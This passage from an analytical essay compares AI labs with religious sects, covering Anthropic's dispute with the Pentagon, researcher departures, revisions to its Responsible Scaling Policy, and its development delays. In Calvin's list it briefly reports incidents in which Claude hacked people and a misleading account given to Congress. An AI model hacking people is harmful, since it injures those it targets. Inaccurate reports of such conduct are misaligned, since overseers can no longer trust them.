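| September 25 | An appeals court in Washington upholds a parallel designation under a different law |

Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a security risk or to invoke a law that would treat it as essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions, and the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if those actions stood.

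Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public and had denied the company a fair process. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that two of the three appeals court judges rejected the claim of retaliation and thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it.

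Tension between Anthropic and the government clearly rose, because the government began to demand more, even as Anthropic kept only two of its existing restrictions and gave up most of the others. The Jehovah's Witnesses had a similar experience in 1940 over saluting the flag. Stan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* that Anthropic also weakened its safety pledge during the same six months in which its tension with the government rose.

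### When pressure produces resistance

Anthropic gave way to the department on most restrictions but resisted on two, so the government's power alone can't explain the result. Perhaps groups give up peripheral commitments and defend central ones. Anthropic argued in the negotiations that dropping its essential limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

The history of the Mormons shows that this explanation is incomplete, because punishment did make them give up the practice the government objected to. Plural marriage was central to their religion in the nineteenth century, yet the church abandoned it in 1890, after Congress had dissolved the church as a legal corporation and authorized the seizure of much of its property. Official persecution then ended, and Lu and Lang describe how the church centralized its administration and tried to improve its public image.

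Anthropic had alternatives that the Mormons lacked. Lu and Lang discuss the historian Daniel Overmyer's argument that persecuted sects do best where political power is divided, because a group that one ruler suppresses can find protection from another. Princes protected Luther, but sects in imperial China had no other ruler to turn to. The Mormons in Utah lived under federal authority and had lost in the courts. Anthropic had private customers and investors, and a federal judge blocked the government's actions within a month. It could afford to lose a contract worth at most $200 million. A ban on dealing with any military contractor was far more dangerous, and it is hard to know whether Anthropic would have held out if the courts had let that ban stand.

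Industry support for Anthropic was divided. Elon Musk's company xAI had already signed an agreement with the department, and Google was reportedly close to one, according to Common Dreams. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers never raised such concerns. A common industry practice can in this way make the one company that rejects it look unreasonable. But employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did several technology trade associations.

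Publicity probably mattered too. Hegseth issued a public ultimatum with a deadline, so any concession after that would have been an obvious surrender. Private negotiations went better. As late as March 4, one day after the formal designation, a senior department official emailed Amodei a draft agreement and wrote that "we are very close here."

If alternatives and publicity are what allow a lab to resist, pressure from suppliers and investors should be harder to withstand than pressure from the Pentagon. Only a few companies can provide computing power on the scale a frontier lab needs, and a lab that has signed long contracts can't easily leave. Suppliers and investors don't have to issue an ultimatum, so employees and the public may not know when to expect the lab to refuse. Concessions to them may never become public, whereas a fight with the government makes headlines, so a lab's known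 confrontations are likely to make it look more resistant than it is.

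## How competition moves a group and when new breakaways form

Suppliers, investors and governments can press a group to conform because they control things it needs. Rival groups instead compete with it for members and money, and a group that wants to grow has to offer what many people want. Sociologists and economists have used this competition to explain why a sect relaxes its demands and why a stricter one then appears.

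### A bell curve of preferences

People differ in how strict they want their religious group to be. Rodney Stark and Roger Finke assumed that these preferences form a bell curve, with most people wanting a moderately strict group and only a few wanting a very lax or very strict one. A niche is a segment of people who want a similar degree of strictness.

A new sect usually starts at the strict end, where there are few people and the established churches offer little that they want. It can serve those people and stay small. If its leaders want many more members, they have to move toward the middle, where most people are, which leaves the strict end open.

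In this invented example, 100 people each join the group whose strictness is closest to what they prefer, and people equally close to two groups split evenly between them.

| Preferred strictness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 10 | 22 | 30 | 22 | 10 | 3 |

Suppose an established church is at strictness level 3 and a sect is at level 7. The sect attracts 24 people: the 13 at levels 6 and 7, and half of the 22 at level 5. It would attract 50 if it moved to level 5, and 65 at level 4. Once it reaches level 4, the strictest people are far from any group, so someone founds a new sect at level 7 and takes the 13 people at levels 6 and 7. The old sect still has 52 members, more than twice as many as when it was strict, so the prospect of losing its strictest members gives it little reason to stay at level 7.

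The cost of starting a group affects what happens next. McBride (2019), in *Spatial Models of Religious Market Competition*, describes a model in which groups settle close enough together that no newcomer can fit between them, but far enough apart that each has enough members to survive. A higher cost of entry means fewer groups, spaced farther apart, while a larger population can support more of them. In the example, we can express the cost as the number of members a new group needs:

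| Members a new group needs | Strictest level at which it can start |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7 |
| 20 | 6 |
| 30 | 5 |
| 40 | None |

If entry is expensive, a breakaway group has to start close to the group it is leaving, and if entry is very expensive, it can't start at all.

Competition can also make a group stricter. McBride describes work by the economists Pedro Barros and Nuno Garoupa on a monopoly church whose members may give up religion altogether. If people get a lot out of simply belonging, the church lowers its demands to keep the less devout. Otherwise, it lets them go and raises its demands to suit the rest.

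Chen, McBride and Short, in *Dynamics of Religious Group Growth and Survival*, modelled people being born into groups, dying, and switching when they meet members of other groups. In their model, very strict groups died out unless their members had many children and kept them in the group, while moderate groups could survive because they appealed to many people. Nobody is born into a lab, so a very strict lab would have to keep recruiting from the few people who want that much strictness.

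### Drift over two generations

A group can drift even if its leaders aren't trying to expand it. *Dynamics of the Religious Economy* (Montgomery, 1996) models denominations that change because their members do. The model assumes that people with higher incomes prefer less strict denominations. If children stay in their parents' denomination, some will be richer or poorer than their parents, so the denomination's mix of classes changes, and its strictness changes with it. New denominations then form in the niches that older ones have abandoned.

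In an invented example, 30 poor people prefer a strictness of 8, 30 middle-class people prefer 5, and 30 rich people prefer 2. Each class starts with its own group, and a group's strictness is the average of what its members prefer.

Each family then has as many children as it has parents. Of the 30 children of poor families, 15 stay poor, ten become middle-class and five become rich. The children of rich families do the reverse, with 15 staying rich, ten becoming middle-class and five becoming poor. Middle-class families' children divide equally among the three classes. There are still 30 people in each class, but they are no longer sorted into separate groups. The sect's new strictness is:

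(15 × 8 + 10 × 5 + 5 × 2) ÷ 30 = 6

No group now offers a strictness of 8, the level 30 poor people want. Suppose someone founds a new sect at that level and all 30 join.

| Group | First generation | Second generation | After the new sect forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sect | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Middle-class church | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Rich people's church | 2 | 4 | 3.2 |
| New sect | – | – | 8 |

The original sect drifts twice, from 8 to 6 because some of its children have risen, and from 6 to 4 because the people who still wanted strictness have left. But the strictest group in the population is at 8 both at the start and at the end. Someone who followed only the original sect would see a steep decline and miss that strict religion was doing as well as before. If Anthropic drifts, people worried about AI risk will likewise want to know whether another lab takes its place.

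Loyalty can interrupt this cycle. Suppose people change groups only if the new one is more than 2.5 levels closer to their preference. The poor members of the original sect would gain only 2 levels by leaving, so they stay and keep it at level 6. Only the 15 poor people in the other two churches join the new sect. In Montgomery's model, denominations can drift and make room for new sects, keep the same strictness, or become stricter over time, depending on how strong loyalty is and how it relates to strictness.

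The model's weakest assumption is that members want a laxer group as they get richer. Survey evidence for this is thin, but the later steps don't depend on it. Anything that changes the mix of members, such as rapid hiring, could start the same sequence.

### When moderation lets in a stricter rival

Economists have also modelled a dominant church that chooses its demands knowing that a stricter rival may enter. The dominant church cares mainly about its size, and the rival cares more about how much time each member gives. When the dominant church becomes more lenient, a rival that enters becomes stricter, because devout people are more dissatisfied and the rival can ask more of them. In one numerical example, the dominant church lowers its demand from 20 percent of its members' time to 9 percent, and the rival raises its own from 40 percent to 45.

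The rival enters only if starting a new group is cheap enough. With the same values, the outcomes are roughly these:

| Cost of starting a rival | Dominant church's demand | Rival's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 percent | 40 percent |
| Intermediate | 30 percent | Stays out |
| High | 20 percent | Stays out |

When breaking away is moderately hard, the dominant church becomes stricter solely to keep a rival out, and nobody breaks away. If breaking away is very hard, the church faces no threat and can be as lenient as it likes.

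Two historical cases fit the model. The Catholic Church in Latin America had become more moderate before strict Pentecostal churches became the region's fastest-growing religious groups in the 1980s. Pentecostals grew from about 3 percent of Brazil's population in 1980 to 14.5 percent in 2010, and around half of those surveyed had converted from Catholicism. In Egypt, the governments of Nasser and Sadat took control of the religious establishment and made it more moderate, and the stricter Muslim Brotherhood later won the presidency. But both countries also went through economic hardship, which tends to make people more religious, so it is unclear how much of the strict groups' growth came from the established religious institutions becoming more moderate.

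### What makes a denomination split

People may want a stricter group for decades without anyone founding one. Sutton and Chaves (2004), in *Explaining Schism in American Protestant Denominations, 1890–1990*, tested what makes a split more likely. They collected the histories of 178 Baptist, Lutheran, Methodist and Presbyterian or Reformed denominations, which had 68 schisms in total.

The researchers used event-history analysis, which treats each year in the life of each denomination as a separate observation. For each one, they recorded whether a schism occurred and what the denomination was like at the time, then estimated how each characteristic raised or lowered the yearly risk of schism. This method uses the thousands of observations without a schism as well as the few with one. The average risk was less than 1 percent a year.

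Larger denominations split more often. Sutton and Chaves estimate that doubling the membership raised the risk of schism by about 35 percent. The risk was also five times as high one year after a founding or merger as one year after a schism. Congregations are expected to support a new central body after a founding or merger, which some resent, whereas a schism separates the people who disagree. The effects of these events faded within about 20 years, roughly the time it takes for a new generation to replace the people who remember them.

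More plentiful resources had no detectable effect on schisms, which were no more common when more Americans were Protestants or when fewer businesses were failing. Wars, immigration, recent schisms in other denominations and growth in a denomination's own bureaucracy also made no clear difference.

Sutton and Chaves conclude that disagreement alone doesn't cause a schism, because every denomination has some. Methodists had disagreed about slavery since 1784 and had lived with a compromise since 1816. The church split only after its governing conference tried in 1844 to remove a southern bishop who had become a slaveholder. In doing so, the conference asserted its authority over a question it had previously left partly open.

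OpenAI's history is consistent with the finding about structure. The Amodeis and their colleagues founded Anthropic two years after Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, and Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence seven months after the directors tried to remove Altman. If the pattern holds for labs, Anthropic's risk of a schism should be unusually high now, because it has grown very large and has just become a public company. But these are only two cases, and Sutton and Chaves thought the pattern was most likely to extend to organizations that rely on voluntary commitment, such as political parties and unions.

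The finding about resources probably doesn't carry over to AI labs. When a denomination splits, the breakaway group starts with existing congregations, including their members and income. Researchers who leave a lab take their knowledge with them, but not the lab's data centers or models.

### The race to the top

Models like these treat people's preferences as fixed, so a group can only choose its position among them. But Anthropic's founders hoped to change what the rest of the industry wanted. Amodei, the company's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they have to match its responsible practices if those practices attract the best recruits. Amodei says he asks people who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. In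 his experience, once a few candidates do this, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in that practice.

If the argument is right, a safety-founded lab can move into the crowded middle without giving up its purpose, because its presence there makes competitors more cautious. The argument also implies that a lab too small to draw competition would have little influence.

Amodei says the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He adds that the approach still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. The disagreement is therefore about how much extra influence a lead gives a company and how much time is lost when the field speeds up.

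The disagreement depends on whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier adds more safety work than is lost by shortening the time available. Suppose that without Anthropic, the industry would do 10 units of safety work a year for six years before dangerous systems arrived. With Anthropic, it does 15 units a year, but the extra competition brings those systems two years sooner. The total is 60 units in both cases. For Amodei to be right, the yearly gain in safety work has to be larger or the loss of time smaller. Nobody seems to have measured either one.

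Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that competing does too much harm, because Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers also benefited through distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run, and describes its founding premise as sincere.

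Zarkesh's more original argument is that the strategy gives Anthropic's employees a reason to keep a low opinion of competitors. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, which can justify almost any compromise that prevents it from falling behind. But this justification works only if the competitors are worse, so employees who thought better of OpenAI would have to think worse of their own work. Zarkesh fears that this makes Anthropic less able to cooperate on slowing down, since any agreement would require some trust between the labs.

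Zarkesh describes a lab that has come to resemble its competitors in how hard it pushes the frontier but still regards them much as a sect regards the church it left. In Stark and Bainbridge's terms, the lab's difference from its competitors has fallen, but its antagonism toward them hasn't. Sect-to-church theory doesn't predict this combination. On Pope's checklist, a sect that is becoming a church stops ridiculing the established churches and starts to cooperate with them. A lab that grew more like its competitors but stayed antagonistic would take on the burdens of competing without gaining the tolerance between groups that usually comes with becoming a denomination.

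This is one person's account, and Zarkesh admits to fully noticing the bias only after leaving. Amodei's recent proposals are also some evidence against it. He now argues that democratic governments and the industry should govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States should try to coordinate with China on safety. A good test would be whether Anthropic supports a specific agreement that puts it at a disadvantage to OpenAI.

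### Where the dissenters of 2026 went

Jacob Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, the lab with the stricter reputation. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026).

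Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity to leave. Equity, like the loyalty in the example of the two generations, keeps people in a group that no longer suits them. Two senior colleagues who agreed with much of what he wrote have stayed. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. People who stay and criticize can influence the company more easily than they could from outside.

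Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organization that assesses the risks of AI systems. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that another researcher, Josh Engels, also moved to independent safety research.

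Coxon, Benton and Zarkesh are three people out of more than 5,000, so their leaving can't have changed the average view at Anthropic by much. Their next steps are more informative. Coxon took his case to the public, Benton joined an evaluator and Zarkesh wrote to former colleagues. None of them has announced a new lab, whereas Anthropic's founders started a competitor when they lost confidence in OpenAI.

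### Who fills the empty niche

No frontier lab founded over safety seems to have appeared since Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, although a small or secretive one could have escaped notice. Researchers have left Anthropic to start companies. *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) describes one whose two founders had spent barely a year there. Mirendil plans to sell AI that improves itself, which is what Coxon and Benton fear. Sects break away to be stricter than their parent group, but Mirendil's founders left to do something less cautious.

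Computing costs may have stopped the cycle. A preacher can start a new sect with little more than a rented hall. Mirendil's $200 million is a lot for a new company, but it is about one four-thousandth of the roughly $800 billion Anthropic has committed to spend on computing power. A lab that wanted to match the frontier would have to raise far more, mostly from investors who expect a return. In the bell-curve example, a group that needed 30 members had to start at level 5 instead of 7. A new lab might similarly have to make so many concessions to raise the money that it would start close to where Anthropic is now.

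High entry costs would also protect Anthropic. In the model of the dominant church, an intermediate cost of entry kept the church strict because a rival might otherwise take its most devout members. When the cost was high, the church could relax. If no one can afford to found a stricter lab, Anthropic has less reason to fear losing its most cautious employees. The barrier was lower when Anthropic faced it in 2021, and OpenAI had reason to fear losing such employees to a new lab.

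Market growth could partly offset the cost, since a larger population supports more groups in McBride's model. But growth would help a strict lab only if enough of the new customers or investors wanted strictness. The evidence of demand is better among employees. Nolan reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 people working at frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public concern also surged after Coxon's resignation. In the religious models, a strict newcomer is most likely to enter when demand rises suddenly like this.

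Money may not be the only obstacle to new breakaways, because the dissenters' explanation of what went wrong has changed. People who found a sect usually believe that the parent body betrayed its purpose and that a purer group could keep to it. Benton blames the race itself. Anyone who accepts that explanation should expect a new lab to face the same pressure, and would have little reason to found one even if computing power were free. Benton instead wants independent checks and public disclosure, and points out that an agreement between labs to restrain themselves could break current antitrust law.

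Evaluators such as METR can fill part of the niche at a much lower cost, because they don't have to train frontier models. Cautious researchers can go to work for them, so a lab still has some reason to worry about losing those researchers. But an evaluator doesn't sell a competing model, so it can't take customers from a lab that relaxes its standards. It also needs access to the labs' systems to do much of its work.

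## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence promised and did

If no stricter lab is likely to appear soon, it matters more whether the existing ones have kept to their original purpose. All three published promises in their early years, so outsiders can compare these with the labs' later conduct on five indicators: readiness to stop development, position relative to the frontier, access for outside examiners, control by people who are not investors, and revenue given up.

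### OpenAI's charter and changes of structure

OpenAI began as a non-profit so that it wouldn't have to earn a return for anyone. In April 2018 it published a charter in which it promised to stop competing with a rival and start helping it if the rival shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for the promise might be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety.

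OpenAI doesn't appear to have invoked this promise, and it would be hard to prove that it should have, because it decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough. OpenAI also seems to have written the promise for a situation in which one project is clearly ahead, whereas American frontier companies are now rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's place at the frontier fits its early plans, since it said in the same charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence.

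OpenAI's finances changed much more. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the earliest backers. In December 2024 it proposed to end the non-profit's control of that company, but dropped this part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it completed the restructuring, which removed the cap and made the company a public benefit corporation. The non-profit kept about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint the directors, while Microsoft held about 27 percent.

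OpenAI therefore dropped its limit on profits entirely and kept some non-profit control, though that control may be weak in practice. Nearly all the non-profit's directors also sat on the company's board after the restructuring, and when an earlier board dismissed Altman in 2023, he returned within days.

OpenAI also made a promise about safety research that outsiders could measure. In July 2023 it created the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. *Fortune* reported that it never received the promised computing power. OpenAI later closed two more groups, one that studied readiness for AGI and one that promoted the company's mission. A company can close a team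 and continue its work elsewhere, so the missing computing power is better evidence of drift than the closures.

OpenAI's rules for dangerous models have loosened too. Under its first framework, from December 2023, it would stop developing a model whose risk was still "critical" after safeguards. In April 2025 it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had put a similar exception in its policy six months earlier, so OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's example.

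In 2026 OpenAI's leaders talked more about the pace of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that OpenAI wanted democratic governments to set the rules and did not think any single lab should decide how fast AI advances. When Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September, Altman agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). A company can agree without giving anything up, so agreement is much weaker evidence of caution than a delay would be.

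### Safe Superintelligence's single product

Safe Superintelligence made the simplest promise of the three labs. When it launched in June 2024, Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company's first product would be a safe superintelligence and that the company would do nothing else until then. The founders planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

By April 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion, although it had nothing to sell. Sutskever turned away potential buyers that summer, and Gross left. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that going straight to superintelligence was still the default plan but might change. He said that superintelligence could take longer than expected and that letting the world see powerful AI at work before then had value.

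Safe Superintelligence had therefore kept its promise in practice, though it had come to state it less strictly. The company publishes almost nothing about how it tests its models or who could overrule its leaders, so it is hard to say more. Outsiders might learn of any drift only when the company released something.

### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind the frontier

Many of Anthropic's early supporters believed it had promised not to push the frontier. Some remember hearing this from people at the company, many employees dispute it, and no public document seems to contain such a promise. The closest is *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 essay in which Anthropic said it generally did not publish research on improving capabilities, to avoid speeding up progress. Anthropic had also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing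 it. It began releasing Claude only after its gap with the best public models had narrowed.

Holding Claude back may have been one of Anthropic's most expensive decisions, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and took most of the new market. But Anthropic was also planning to lead the field. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that the company had pitched investors on a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and had told them that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

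The public and the investors could therefore have formed opposite expectations. Amodei now says openly that Anthropic's strategy works better when the company is in the lead. Anthropic has clearly moved on this indicator since 2022, but the documents don't support the stronger charge that it broke a promise.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy before 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was a much firmer commitment. One critic recalls employees contrasting it with any vaguer assurances about the frontier and saying that outsiders should hold Anthropic to it. Anthropic (2023) aimed the first version at catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

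The policy worked a little like the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) matched a range of capabilities with the safeguards they required. Anthropic regularly tested its models to see whether they were approaching the next level. If a model reached that level before the safeguards were ready, the company would stop training more powerful models or delay releasing them. Anthropic called this perhaps the policy's most notable feature in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement about a British government proposal.

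Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that even the first version of the commitment let Anthropic loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards in a much more ordinary situation, when another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

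Anthropic also loosened its testing rules. Under the first version, it had to test its models every three months and leave a safety margin large enough for a model to grow about sixfold in effective computing power after a test without reaching the next level. Anthropic (2026) admits in its list of updates that it once finished its tests three days late and that some tests had not been designed to establish the margin. The second version extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic explained that the old deadline led to rushed testing and that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence.

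Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in March 2025, removed a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below it. Version 2.2, released on May 14, 2025, no longer required the policy's stronger ASL-3 protections to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing models. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under those protections.

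Anthropic gave a technical reason for each of these changes, and some of the reasons are good. It also added requirements, including capability reports and more ways for outsiders to comment. But its changes to the rules on when to test or stop usually gave it more leeway. This resembles O'Dea's dilemma of delimitation, with the added difficulty that Anthropic has to obey the rules it revises.

Even so, Anthropic's central commitment remained in place until 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

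### What version 3 removed and added

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold at which AI could do the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later version 3.0 of the policy took effect, without that threshold. Williams and Freund describe the main changes:

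| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Pause if safeguards can't keep risk acceptable, unless rivals lack equivalent ones | No general commitment to pause |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Written case for safety once AI can replace an entry-level researcher | Only the higher threshold remains, at which AI doubles the rate of progress |
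| Reports | Capabilities and safeguards | Overall risk every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |
| Future plans | Safeguards specified for two levels ahead | Safeguards for the next level, and a public list of safety goals that don't bind the company |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and, in two situations, a duty to delay models that could dramatically speed up research. An appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out both situations. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has a clear lead over every competitor and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors can make such an argument and it can't match them.

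Neither rule applies when several companies are close together and some of them are careless. Anthropic thinks this is the likely situation and gave it as the reason for the change, arguing that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

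Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came around to it. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused anyway, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also accept Anthropic's argument that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards. The February timing fits this explanation and the suspicion that Anthropic removed the rule just as it was about to matter equally well.

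Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many other observers concluded Anthropic had broken its word. That slightly overstates the case, since the policy always allowed for changes and contained an exception that applied if rivals were careless. But Anthropic let people believe the commitment was stronger than it was, and benefited from their trust.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest documented case of drift at any of the three labs. Anthropic moved toward what other companies were willing to promise, citing their behavior as the reason. It argued that it had to keep competing to do any good, much as Niebuhr's sects relaxed their demands to survive.

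Anthropic kept revising the policy. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 followed in July.

In November 2026 Anthropic said that its models had met its threshold for dramatically speeding up AI research. The 2025 policy probably required a model at that level to have security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing it. Under the commitment it had since removed, Anthropic would have had to meet that standard, use its exception or stop, whereas version 3 let it decide for itself.

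### From the option to pause to an actual delay

In June 2026, a few months after giving up its own commitment to pause, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. It warned that this would not be easy to arrange, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and anyone who kept going during a pause could take the lead (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

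In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He also proposed that companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies.

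Trent regarded the essay, which appeared days after Coxon's resignation, as marketing. He argued that slowing frontier development would protect the companies already leading it. His suspicion is reasonable, but the essay alone can't prove or disprove it, and what Anthropic gave up afterwards is better evidence.

On November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay with several measures that news reports tended to run together. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, gives the terms:

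- Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse, improve. Some launches have already slipped.
- It has postponed pretraining of its next generation of models, the long first stage of training, from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by then.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving future ones.

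The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security, after moving dozens earlier. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" for companies that are a few months apart. But Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes his footnote that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up some of the delay, though far from all of it. When Anthropic starts training, it will have better methods than it had in November.

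In a forecasting model used by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about 5 to 7 percent of its length. Lifland thinks the model's figure is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over AI research, Lifland estimates that it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

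Both could be right about the six weeks, because they are measuring different things. A company can lose customers by releasing a product late, even if AI as a whole arrives almost as soon. Investors didn't seem to expect much damage, though. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since there were also rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

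Some critics think that even a much longer delay wouldn't be enough. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) argues that anyone who builds superintelligence because others will build it anyway has a duty to do everything possible to change that situation. These arguments are about whether Anthropic is doing enough. They don't by themselves show that it has drifted, because a lab could keep all its promises and still do too little.

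### Nathan Calvin's list and Dario Amodei's answer

In October 2026 the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic had become, and listed nine of its recent actions. Mowshowitz gives the list in full:

1. It set up a team to design its own chips.
2. It made deals for $500 billion of computing power.
3. Claude now leads 26 percent of its AI development tasks.
4. It spends heavily on computing power to speed up AI research.
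5. It dropped the commitment to pause in version 3 of the RSP.
6. It created a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on models used inside the company.
7. It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked people were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, then walked this back.
8. It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after a White House accord on AI.
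9. It gave Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law.

Amodei replied by listing commercially costly things Anthropic had done in the same year. It supported SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, when regulation was unpopular. It put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed Mythos, clashed with the Department of Defense, supported limits on chip exports, and refused to sell to companies based in China. He also mentioned his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's long safety reports, and a gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

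He described Calvin's first four items as ordinary business that predated the call for a slower pace. He defended the fifth and sixth as necessary flexibility and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. He thought the costly choices far outweighed the items on Calvin's list.

Counting the items on each side doesn't help much, because some say little about drift:

| Action | Listed by | Indicator | What it suggests |
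|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion of computing deals | Calvin | None | A possible cause of drift, not a sign of it |
| Claude leading 26 percent of AI development tasks | Calvin | Position relative to the frontier | Moving toward the industry, or ahead of it |
| Version 3 of the RSP | Calvin | Readiness to stop | Moving toward the industry |
| Delaying Mythos | Amodei | Readiness to stop; revenue given up | Staying different |
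| Strict biological safeguards | Amodei | Revenue given up | Staying different, if they turn away paying customers |
| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | Amodei | Revenue given up | Staying different, if rivals do sell |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Amodei | None | An argument, which costs little |
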